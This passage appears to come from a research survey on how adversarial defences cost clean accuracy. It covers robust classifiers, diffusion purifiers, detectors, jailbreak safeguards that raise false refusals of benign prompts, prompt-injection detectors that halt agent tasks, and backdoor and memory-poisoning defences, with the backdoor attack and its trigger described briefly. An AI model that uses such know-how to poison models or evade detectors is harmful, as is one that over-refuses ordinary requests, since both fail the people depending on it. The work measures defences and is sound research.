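Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used better image generators and more computation to reach 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. Its scaling laws also predict a ceiling on robust accuracy. At this attack budget, people could not recognise many of the attacked images that the best model got wrong, so a perfect robust score may not be a sensible target.

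### A robust and an ordinary model together

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, leave both models as they are and combine their outputs:

mixed output = (1 − α) · ordinary model's output + α · robust model's output

Each output is a list of class probabilities, and the weight α is at least ½. Bai and colleagues found that many robust models are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, and the method relies on this difference. An ordinary model under attack is often confidently wrong, so its confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether it is right. MixedNUTS therefore discards that confidence by giving the ordinary model's chosen class a probability of 1.

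The ordinary model's choice then replaces the robust model's only if the two choices differ and the robust model's probabilities for them are less than (1 − α)/α apart. On CIFAR-10, α is 0.999, so those probabilities must be almost equal. To produce these near-ties at the right times, MixedNUTS first transforms the robust model's scores with a function that narrows small gaps between them and widens large ones. A short search sets the function's three parameters without any retraining.

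These are the clean and robust accuracies, in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by versions of AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Robust model | Mixture | Clean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | −3.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | −8.30 |
| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | −4.70 |

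Bai and colleagues emphasise the mixture's improvement over the robust model. On CIFAR-100, it gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. The clean difference in the last column follows from the ordinary model's accuracy, which they report in their appendix. The mixture recovers between a third and a half of the gap in clean accuracy between the robust and ordinary models. The ordinary model is a natural baseline because anyone who runs the mixture already has it and could run it alone. On CIFAR-10, running it alone would take a fifth of the mixture's computation.

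The robust-accuracy figures deserve some trust because Bai and colleagues designed attacks specifically for the mixture. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 42.97% under an attack that did not bypass the transformation and 41.80% under the stronger attack.

### Training across attack strengths

Training with a smaller perturbation budget reduces clean accuracy less but gives less protection. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) aims to combine the benefits of several budgets in one network. The network receives the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal signals. During training, the budget varies at random among 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255. A budget of 0, which means a clean image, is given extra weight and accounts for three draws in seven in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

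Hou and Liu compare the network with an undefended ResNet-18. The columns give accuracy in per cent on clean images and under a 20-step gradient attack:

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| New network, input set to the true budget | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
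| New network, input fixed at 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
| New network, input fixed at 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 |

Getting both the clean difference of −1.24 points and the 45.16% robust accuracy in the third row requires knowing in advance whether each image is under attack, and how strongly. An operator who knew this could send clean images to the undefended model and attacked ones to the adversarially trained model, and lose no clean accuracy. Otherwise, the operator has to set the network's attack-budget input to one value for all images. At 8/255 the clean difference is −7.65 points, and at 0 the robust accuracy against the strongest attack is 11.68%. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs the budget as an input, and leave the case of an unknown budget to future work.

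At a fixed 8/255, the network gains 3.4 points of clean accuracy over ordinary adversarial training but loses 6 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, where it has 25.28% and the adversarially trained model has 31.29%. With a larger network, the robust accuracies are 24.47% and 37.51%. Without AutoAttack, the network appears to be the more robust of the two. The AutoAttack results are in Hou and Liu's appendix and contradict their statement that the method matches or beats the best adversarially trained model at every budget and under every attack.

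The extra weight on clean images has mixed effects. On ResNet-18, raising the clean share of draws from one in five to three in seven improved both clean and robust accuracy. On the larger network, raising it from one in five to one in two increased clean accuracy by 0.7 points but reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 by 4.6 points.

### Weaker perturbations near the decision boundary

Wang and colleagues found that full-strength perturbations of borderline images add little robustness, so their *Robust Alignment* method weakens those perturbations. It also adds a second term to the training objective. For this term, the method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or flipping, and attacks both. It then blends the attacked copies and trains the model so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. This is meant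 to make the model's output change gradually as the input changes.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, the method reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for standard adversarial training. On a larger network, clean accuracy rose only from 87.49% to 87.54%. A version built on a stronger existing method reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% robust accuracy.

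Wang and colleagues compare these results only with other defended models. As a rough comparison, Hou and Liu's undefended ResNet-18 had 95.09% clean accuracy, about 11 points more than the 83.69% here, although the training set-ups differ. The 0.77-point improvement is therefore small compared with the loss that probably remains.

Wang, Ding and Wang likewise compare their sparse fine-tuning method only with other defended models. The method starts from a pretrained network and updates the roughly 5% of parameters that adversarial training affects most strongly. It aims to preserve clean accuracy by leaving the rest unchanged. On one vision transformer, its clean accuracy was 3.04 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. But the parameters selected for robustness also matter for ordinary performance. When the researchers set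 them to zero in an adversarially trained model, clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 29.82%.

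## Why do purifiers, detectors and language-model safeguards also cost clean performance?

A defence can lower clean performance without changing the model. A purifier alters the model's input, and a detector or filter withholds some of the model's answers. Neither can reliably distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones, so both also act on clean inputs.

### Purifiers erase useful detail

A diffusion purifier must add enough noise to obscure the attacker's pattern, and that noise also obscures fine detail. The generative model that removes the noise replaces the lost detail with plausible guesses. These guesses rarely matter when the task is to label a photograph of a dog and only the fur has changed, but a single changed digit produces a wrong answer when the task is to read a phone number.

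In November 2026, Lin and colleagues measured this loss for an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. They tested it on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, and on the web shop described earlier. The purifiers' diffusion model works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, so Lin and colleagues cut each picture into overlapping tiles of that size, which preserves its full resolution. They also ran one purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, in its original form, which shrinks the whole picture to 256 × 256.

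The agent answered the same TextVQA questions with and without each purifier. The table shows the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the held-out questions, which were not used to choose the settings. Robust accuracy was measured on faintly perturbed versions of 126 images that the undefended agent had handled well. It was 22.8% without a purifier.

| Purifier | Clean cost, development | Clean cost, held-out | Robust accuracy |
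|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, shrunk picture | 35.7 | 41.5 (38.3 to 44.6) | – |
| Divide-and-Conquer, tiles | 4.0 | 5.9 (4.0 to 7.9) | 87.6 |
| SSNI, tiles | 2.8 | 2.1 (−0.5 to 4.8) | 84.7 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | −0.8 | −0.1 (−2.0 to 1.7) | 60.6 |

Formal tests put the drop in clean accuracy below 8 points for two of the purifiers mentioned earlier, SSNI and DiffCAP. The same tests, on the held-out questions, confirmed that the shrinking version lowers it by more than 20 points. Most of the 41.5-point drop comes from the shrinking itself, which reduces a letter 12 pixels across in a 1,024-pixel-wide photograph to 3 pixels, too small to read.

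The tiled version may reduce clean performance more on other models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shrinking version reduced it by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than the tiled version did, which implies that tiling still reduced it by about 26 points.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on how many times the purifier runs. Its noise is random, so two purified copies of the same picture can lead to different answers. The tiled Divide-and-Conquer reduces clean accuracy by 10.8 points when scored on single copies, but by only 4.0 with a vote over 20 copies. At 1.4 seconds per copy, the vote takes about 28 seconds per picture if the copies run one after another. Lin and colleagues chose the voting rule that gave the best clean accuracy on the development questions, which may partly explain why the loss was larger on the held-out ones.

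Purifying only part of the image doesn't help. When Lin and colleagues purified only the tiles that contained text, the agent lost about as much accuracy as when they purified everything. Purifying only the other tiles caused no measurable loss, but attacks do the most damage in the text tiles, so an operator can't leave those unpurified.

Adding more noise improves robustness only up to a point. On the web-shop pages, the undefended agent had a clean accuracy of 93.0%. Raising a fixed noise level from 0.048 to 0.175 (on a scale from 0 to 1) lowered clean accuracy only from 91.5% to 90.5%, while robust accuracy against visible perturbations rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. With a slightly different procedure and a level of 0.4 over the whole page, clean accuracy fell to 81.5% and robust accuracy was 80.8%. Divide-and-Conquer, which used less noise on most of the page, reached a robust accuracy of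 87.5%. These robust accuracies are for an attacker who didn't know about the purifier. Against one who did, Divide-and-Conquer's robust accuracy fell to 57.5%.

### Detectors reject clean inputs

Suppose a classifier gets a share *a* of clean inputs right, and a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of clean inputs, its false positive rate. If the system declines to answer flagged inputs and each refusal counts as a failure, then

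clean accuracy with the detector = a − (share of clean inputs that are both correctly classified and flagged)

If false alarms are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, a false-alarm rate of *f* lowers clean accuracy from *a* to *a*(1 − *f*). In the worst case, every false alarm falls on a correct answer, and clean accuracy drops by *f*. In the best case, the alarms fall on the classifier's mistakes first, and clean accuracy doesn't drop until there are more alarms than mistakes.

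Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 92.5% clean accuracy without it. The second and last columns here follow from their figures by arithmetic, and all values are percentages:

| False positive rate | Predicted, a(1 − f) | Measured clean accuracy | Accuracy on accepted images |
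|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| 10 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 94.1 |
| 25 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 95.6 |
| 50 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 97.4 |

Measured accuracy is slightly higher than predicted because the detector flags the classifier's mistakes more often than its correct answers. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector flags 5% of clean images, but the classifier would have got about 1.2 percentage points of these wrong anyway, so accuracy falls by about 3.8 points. For the same reason, accuracy on accepted images rises as the detector rejects more images. Here it rises by 0.9 points, so a paper that reported only accuracy on accepted images could present the loss as a gain.

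Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the detector lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raises robust accuracy against a one-step gradient attack from 25.8% to 71.4%, if a detected attack counts as a success for the defence. On that basis, the detector reduces total errors only if more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. With 5% false positives, the break-even point is about 5.7%. At that setting, if only one input in a thousand were an attack, about 98% of alarms would be false, even if the detector caught every attack.

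The false positive rate is only reliable for images from the same source as those used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues set the threshold by scoring a sample of clean images. With 99 images and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. If new images come from a different source, the ranks may not be equally likely and the 5% limit may not hold.

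One test of a detector used clean images with random noise added, and kept only those on which the classifier's prediction stayed the same. With its threshold set for 5% false positives, the detector flagged fewer than 5% of the images when the noise was at most 8/255, and 17.5% when it was at most 32/255. In a separate test of image degradation, it flagged 6.5% of blurred images, 35.0% of images with Gaussian noise and 78.8% of pixelated ones. A detector that meets its target in the laboratory could therefore reject most pictures from a poor camera.

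Setting a new threshold for each kind of degradation brought the rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. Resetting the threshold requires clean examples from the new source, and it can let more attacks through. In a related analysis across 12 combinations of datasets and models, a threshold set on noisy images caught 79.8% of attacks, while one set on cropped images caught 96.1%.

The more steps an agent's task takes, the more chances a detector has to raise a false alarm. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 97 tasks, such as managing email or paying bills, which took up to 18 tool calls each. A detector checked what each tool returned and stopped the agent at the first alarm. With no attack present, adding the detector cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

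A modest error rate per check would be enough to do this. If a task involves ten checks, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of such tasks stop early. The model and the detector are both from 2024, so the figures are dated, but the same calculation applies to any detector that checks every step. Several other defences in the same experiment raised the share of tasks completed. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because those defences put more emphasis on the user's original instructions.

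### Safeguards refuse or alter benign requests

Some safeguards for language models change the prompt or the model, which can affect every answer. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven jailbreak defences on seven models. One screens prompts for improbable text, four modify the prompt (by adding a safety reminder, for example), and two fine-tune the model. The study used published fine-tuned models, which were available for only three of the seven, so it did not test every defence on every model.

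They measured accuracy on 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard knowledge test. For false refusals, they used 500 prompts that sound harmful but mostly aren't, such as "how to kill a mosquito". These are the results without a defence and with whichever defence did worst on each measure, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy: undefended → worst | False refusals: undefended → worst |
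|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.2 | 18 → 11 | 7 → 42 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 54 → 52 | 5 → 13 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 48 → 47 | 11 → 40 |
| Llama2 | 31 → 2 | 46 → 91 |
| Llama3 | 66 → 58 | 19 → 95 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65 → 46 | 8 → 39 |
| GPT-4 | 77 → 77 | 9 → 22 |

Llama2's score fell to 2%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the drop. Mai and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it did not follow the required format, so the defence probably made the model refuse to answer or ignore the format. One fine-tuned version of Mistral-v0.2 appeared to improve, from 18% to 50%, because it followed the format better.

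GPT-4's accuracy rose to 82% with two of the prompt defences, possibly because its reasoning was longer. A 5-point gain on 570 questions is near the limit of what chance could produce, though a paired test might settle whether the gain is real. The prompt screen did not lower any model's clean performance on either measure, but it did not reduce the success of attacks either.

False refusals rose much more consistently than accuracy fell. On GPT-3.5, a simple safety reminder left accuracy almost unchanged, at 66%, but increased false refusals from 8% to 38%. A researcher who tested only accuracy would have missed this increase. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Mai and colleagues chose prompts likely to provoke refusals, half of them labelled "controversial".

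On ordinary traffic, the published rates are far lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a safeguard covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial from December 2025. This is the share of individual queries flagged, including any that deserved it, so it is not directly comparable with the original system's 0.38%, which is an increase in refusals over a sample of conversations. The researchers' own version of the original system refused 0.073% of production queries, which suggests a much smaller improvement than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

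Safeguards with a wider scope interfere more often. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and pass the query to a weaker model. That figure also includes requests the safeguards are meant to catch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it judged that misuse could cause catastrophic harm. An August update cut the number of biology-related queries passed to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

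Some of the loss in clean performance is therefore deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifier to block a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It reports fewer false positives with Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

A model that refuses few benign requests on average can still refuse many in one field. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked several models to screen biological sequences, including 100 benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the benign sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Measuring how many of these refusals a particular safeguard caused would require an undefended version of each model. The models' reported error rates also exclude refused sequences, much as a detector's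 accuracy on accepted images excludes the rejected ones.

Passing a query to a weaker model lowers clean performance less than refusing it, provided the weaker model can sometimes do the task. If a safeguard diverts a share *s* of benign tasks, clean performance falls by *s* times the difference between the two models' success rates on those tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. If Fable 5 would also have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, the safeguards lowered the overall pass rate by 0.8 points, but those tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

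## What should the defended model be compared with?

The difference in clean accuracy between a defended model and an undefended baseline depends on which baseline is used, and there is usually more than one candidate. Someone choosing a model to deploy needs a comparison with the best alternative, to see how much accuracy the defended model gives up. A researcher measuring the effect of the defence itself needs a baseline that is the same in every other respect. The two comparisons can give results many percentage points apart, and for some models the results have opposite signs.

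### One set of robust models, several baselines

Bunzel took 186 defended classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard and compared their clean accuracy with several undefended references. Two of these were the best and the median model on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. Another was an undefended model with the same architecture as the defended one. The table gives the mean clean difference in percentage points:

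| Dataset and attack budget | Models | Against best model | Against median model | Against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, overall change of 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
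| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

(The budget in the second row limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, not the largest change to one pixel value.)

On ImageNet, comparing the defended model with an undefended model of the same architecture, rather than with the best model, halves the apparent loss in accuracy. The rest of the gap arises because the robust models use weaker architectures, which matters to someone choosing a model but isn't an effect of adversarial training. The median published accuracy is harder to interpret as a baseline, because published ImageNet accuracies range from 38.1% to 91.0% and the lowest come from models given only one or a few examples of each class.

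The averages also depend on which defended models are on the leaderboard. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the first row date from 2018 to 2024 and include a small network with a provable robustness guarantee but only 44.73% clean accuracy. The ten most robust are on average 5.9 points below the best undefended model, about half the loss in the table.

For some models, the choice of baseline determines whether the defended model shows a gain or a loss in clean accuracy. The most robust model in the second row has 95.51% clean accuracy, which is 0.17 points above its matched baseline and 3.99 points below the best CIFAR-10 model. MixedNUTS has clean accuracy 0.4 points above the undefended classifier that RobustBench lists for comparison, but below the ordinary model in its own mixture. A paper on either model could truthfully report a gain by using the first of the two baselines given here.

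Comparing a defended model with an undefended one of the same architecture is the better way to isolate the effect of the defence, but Bunzel did not train the baselines. Their accuracies come from papers and public model collections, which give different figures. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses 96.0%, while RobustBench's undefended copy has an accuracy of 94.78%.

Training recipes can matter even more. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers two sets of trained weights for the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, an older one with 76.1% accuracy and a newer one with 80.9%. Both use the same architecture, and PyTorch's *How to Train State of the Art Models Using TorchVision Latest Primitives* attributes the gain to a new training recipe. Bunzel uses the older weights. If a defended ResNet-50 was trained with some of the newer techniques, comparing it with those weights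 would understate the accuracy lost to the defence. The 4.7-point gap is more than half of the average accuracy loss on ImageNet.

Training data can also differ. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench used 300 million generated images, which the published baselines did not have. As with self-training, a comparison with a baseline that lacks the extra images understates how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

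Finally, 94 of the 184 architecture matches are proxies, because Bunzel could find no published accuracy for the exact network. Bunzel matches WideResNet-70-16, for example, to the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If a proxy is less accurate than the exact network would be, this also makes the loss look smaller.

The CIFAR-100 proxies appear to contain an error in the other direction. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel places it 20.21 points below its proxy, so the proxy must have 95.34%. Bunzel gives exactly that figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is much harder, and its main reference model, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75%. If Bunzel mistakenly used CIFAR-10 accuracies in the CIFAR-100 comparison, the average of −17.5 exaggerates the loss. The −14.0 from exact matches is safer, although it covers only 10 of the 38 models.

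The broad finding holds despite these problems. With the architecture matched, adversarial training against the usual attacks lowers clean accuracy by roughly 8 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by more on CIFAR-100. But the baselines are too rough to support a claim about a difference of a point or two in a single model.

### A never-poisoned twin

One way to avoid mismatched baselines is to compare a model with itself before and after the defence. Researchers who study backdoors usually do this. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data by adding a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the images and changing their labels. The trained model works normally on clean images but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appears. Many defences try to remove the backdoor by training the poisoned model further or deleting parts of it. Researchers then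 report how much the defence lowered that model's accuracy on clean images.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show that this comparison can mislead even though it involves only one model. For each poisoned model, they trained a twin with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, then applied the same defence to it. The twin has no backdoor, so removing one can't explain any accuracy it loses. Xu et al. call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

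The twins are not perfectly clean, because BackdoorBench, the benchmark Xu and colleagues studied, doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. The researchers poisoned at most ten of the 50,000 images and kept a twin only if the trigger worked less than 5% of the time. In a check with no poisoned images, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

With a twin, the reported clean difference splits exactly into three parts:

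reported Δ = Δ(twin) + [Δ(poisoned) − Δ(twin)] + [accuracy of the poisoned model − accuracy of the reported baseline]

Δ(twin) and Δ(poisoned) are the changes in each model's clean accuracy when the defence is applied. The bracket after Δ(twin) is the extra change that comes with the poisoning. The final bracket is zero when the reported baseline is the poisoned model itself, as it is here. These are results for BadNets, a simple patch attack, on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues report costs, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs:

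| Defence | Reported Δ | Δ on the twin | Extra change with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.01 | −0.13 | −0.88 |
| NAD (distillation) | −2.10 | −0.33 | −1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | +0.22 | −1.05 | +1.27 |
| SAU (unlearning) | −1.39 | −2.70 | +1.31 |
| Mean of seven defences | −2.34 | −1.98 | −0.36 |

On average, about 85% of the reported loss also occurs in a model with no backdoor to remove. The 95% interval for the remaining 0.36 points includes zero. Fine-pruning seems to improve the poisoned model's accuracy slightly, yet it lowers a never-poisoned model's accuracy by a full point. Poisoning had already lowered the model's accuracy by about 2 points, so the defence could recover some of that loss. The last column therefore reflects both the effect of removing the backdoor and the poisoned model's lower starting accuracy, and Xu and colleagues show that these data can't separate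 the two.

An operator with a downloaded model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. If the probability that it does is p, the expected difference in clean accuracy is p · Δ(poisoned) + (1 − p) · Δ(twin). When p is 10%, NAD is expected to lose 0.5 points and SAU 2.6, although SAU loses less in the reported figures. Xu and colleagues found no reliable reversals of this kind on two other attacks, so the ordering may be specific to BadNets.

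The starting point caused a larger problem in three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks: WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, and researchers normally reduce it during training to help the model converge. The configuration files for these attacks schedule the first reduction after 100 epochs (passes through the training data), but training ends at that point, so the reduction never happens. The attacks' original code used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened the runs without moving the reductions.

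The poisoned models are therefore under-trained. A defence that trains them further also completes some of their ordinary training, and the resulting gain looks like a benefit of the defence.

To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. They trained eleven twins for each combination and applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD to each twin. The clean differences are averages over the three defences, with 95% intervals:

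| Attack settings | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Clean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never falls (as supplied) | 91.50% | +1.84 (1.50 to 2.18) |
| WaNet | falls gradually | 94.18% | −0.78 (−0.87 to −0.70) |
| BadNets | falls gradually (as supplied) | 93.71% | −0.50 (−0.59 to −0.42) |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09% | +2.08 (1.76 to 2.40) |

Changing the schedule reversed the sign in both directions. Before training the swapped versions, Xu and colleagues had predicted in writing that the sign would match the schedule, and it did in 131 of the 132 combinations of twin and defence. On the poisoned WaNet models, the apparent gain shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25, with an interval that includes zero. The reversal also appeared with BPP, on CIFAR-100 and with another architecture. A test with 1% of the training data poisoned was void because most of the backdoors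 failed to take hold.

Applying one of these defences to an under-trained model improves its accuracy, but ordinary training with a properly decaying learning rate would have improved it more. The defended WaNet twins averaged about 93.3%, compared with 94.2% for undefended twins trained that way.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the problem had affected published claims by reading 48 papers that proposed backdoor defences and cited BackdoorBench. In two of them, the claim that the defence did not reduce clean accuracy depended on the affected attacks. The paper on TSBD reported average accuracy over eight attacks of 91.70% with the defence and 91.34% without it. When the two affected attacks are excluded, the averages are 91.21% with the defence and 91.46% without it, a slight loss. The paper on CGD reported that the defence raised accuracy by 3.4 points on WaNet. When Xu and colleagues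 ran CGD, about two-thirds of the gain also appeared on the never-poisoned twin, and with a proper schedule the twin lost 0.41 points.

Two out of 48 is a small share, and only one person classified the papers. The schedule also has little effect on comparisons between defences, because every defence tested on the same attack starts from the same poisoned models. The schedule matters when a paper compares a defended model with an undefended one, as it must to claim that the defence doesn't reduce clean accuracy. BackdoorBench's overall rating makes the problem harder to notice because it counts any gain in clean accuracy as zero.

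In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Fewer than half used clean accuracy as a metric, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. They recommend reporting clean accuracy for this case.

### A change of model mistaken for a clean cost

With language-model agents, researchers can change the baseline without noticing. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how much four defences against memory poisoning reduce an agent's performance when there is no attack. An agent with a long-term memory saves facts from its conversations and retrieves them later, so an attacker may be able to plant a false one. Two of the defences follow fixed rules. One blocks messages that contain typical attack phrases, and the other blocks messages that did not come from the user. The other two defences use a language model. An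 anomaly detector screens each message before the agent stores anything from it, and a reranker screens retrieved memories and drops any it classifies as untrustworthy.

Bhowmik tested the agent with no defence, with each defence alone and with all four together. Each test used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark for conversational memory. Bhowmik gave the agent 255 questions. The conversations contained the answers to 200 of them, and the right response to the other 55 was to decline to answer. Bhowmik ran every test three times and kept the agent's model, memory software, prompts and grading the same throughout.

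No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy on the 200 answerable questions. The reranker's difference in clean accuracy was +0.6 points (95% interval −2.6 to 3.8). Across all conditions, the intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points on either side of the estimate. Bhowmik therefore says only that the study detected no loss at this resolution, since it could easily have missed a true loss of a point or two.

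The study also shows how much an agent's accuracy can vary when the defence does nothing. The two rule-based defences never blocked a message, yet accuracy on one conversation was 9.1 points above the baseline with one and 6.1 points above it with the other. The agent rebuilt its memory each time and did not store exactly the same facts.

This variation also makes the anomaly detector's result hard to interpret. The detector blocked only 3 of 750 messages in each repeat, but accuracy rose by 4.7 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 9.1. Bhowmik doesn't count the rise as a benefit, because blocking even one message changes which facts the agent extracts from later ones.

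An earlier version of the study had reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, with an interval that just excluded zero. Bhowmik then discovered that the two conditions had used different models. GPT-4o mini had screened the memories and answered the questions in the reranker condition, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had answered them in the baseline. No error message had appeared, and all the numbers had looked plausible. Running GPT-4o mini without the reranker made it possible to separate the two changes:

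| Change | Clean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different answering model, no defence | −2.9 | −6.9 to 0.8 |
| Reranker added, same model | −1.5 | −5.0 to 2.0 |
| Both, as first reported | −4.4 | −9.0 to −0.05 |

The change of model accounts for about two-thirds of the reported drop in clean accuracy. This share is only a point estimate, since neither that part nor the remainder differs detectably from zero. The +0.6 above is the result with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in every role.

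A company can update a model it hosts without changing the model's name. When Bhowmik reran the earlier code on one conversation, the agent stored 225 memories instead of the original 282, probably because the hosted model had changed. The memory software also inserts the current date into its prompts, which affects what the agent stores. A baseline measured a month before the defended agent may therefore be out of date.

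Measuring accuracy alone also missed most of the reranker's mistakes. The reranker dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, so 14.9% of the questions lost at least one memory. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of these removals without knowing whether the agent had then answered correctly, and Bhowmik decided the four unclear cases. In 48 of the 50, nothing in the memory justified removing it. Of these 48 memories, 26 were relevant to the question, but there were only three cases where the agent answered wrongly and the baseline had answered correctly.

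The reranker was therefore withholding useful information, but too few answers changed for the loss to show up in accuracy. It might show up on questions that depend more heavily on a single memory. Bhowmik recommends reporting accuracy, how often a defence acts on clean inputs, and the extra computation, which was 3.0% more tokens for the reranker.

### Conditions for a fair baseline

To attribute a clean difference to a defence, researchers need a baseline that matches the defended model in six ways:

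1. **Architecture.** Both models use the same network at the same size. For an agent, this includes the underlying language model and the memory software.
2. **Data.** Both train on the same examples, including any unlabelled or generated ones.
3. **Recipe.** Both use the same data augmentation, length of training and learning-rate schedule, except where the defence requires a change. The schedule must also suit the length of the run, since two models can share a recipe that leaves both under-trained.
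4. **Tuning effort.** Both get the same number of attempts to find good settings, such as the learning rate, because the best settings for a defended model may not be the best for an ordinary one.
5. **Checkpoint rule.** Researchers choose which saved version of each model to test in the same way, for example by taking the last one or the one with the highest accuracy on separate validation data.
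6. **Evaluation.** Both face the same items, prompts and scoring, and hosted models run during the same period.

A team has more reason to tune its own defence than the baseline, so it may neglect the baseline. The defence then appears to lose less clean accuracy than it really does. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, cite work in which tuning only three settings made an ordinary baseline better than several specialised methods.

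To study the choice of settings and of the data used to choose them, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five datasets. They picked the best settings either on separate validation data or on the test set itself. Picking on the test set inflated accuracy on every dataset, though often by less than other sources of noise. A comparison is unfair if only one model's settings are picked this way, but when they did it for every model, the rankings barely changed.

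However, a ranking can be correct even when the size of the difference is wrong. If selecting on the test set adds 0.6 points to the defended model's clean accuracy and 0.2 to the baseline's, the measured difference is off by 0.4 points, even though both models followed the same selection rule. That error could decide whether a loss falls within a 1-point margin, so a claim that the defence does not reduce clean accuracy requires selecting both models on validation data separate from the test set.

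Choosing checkpoints carries the same risk. Fregonara and colleagues point out that PyTorch's official example code tests the model after every epoch and keeps the best version, and that for ImageNet this choice often uses the same images as the reported accuracy. If the baseline is chosen this way and the defended model is the last version saved, the baseline has an unfair advantage and the defence appears to reduce clean accuracy more than it does.

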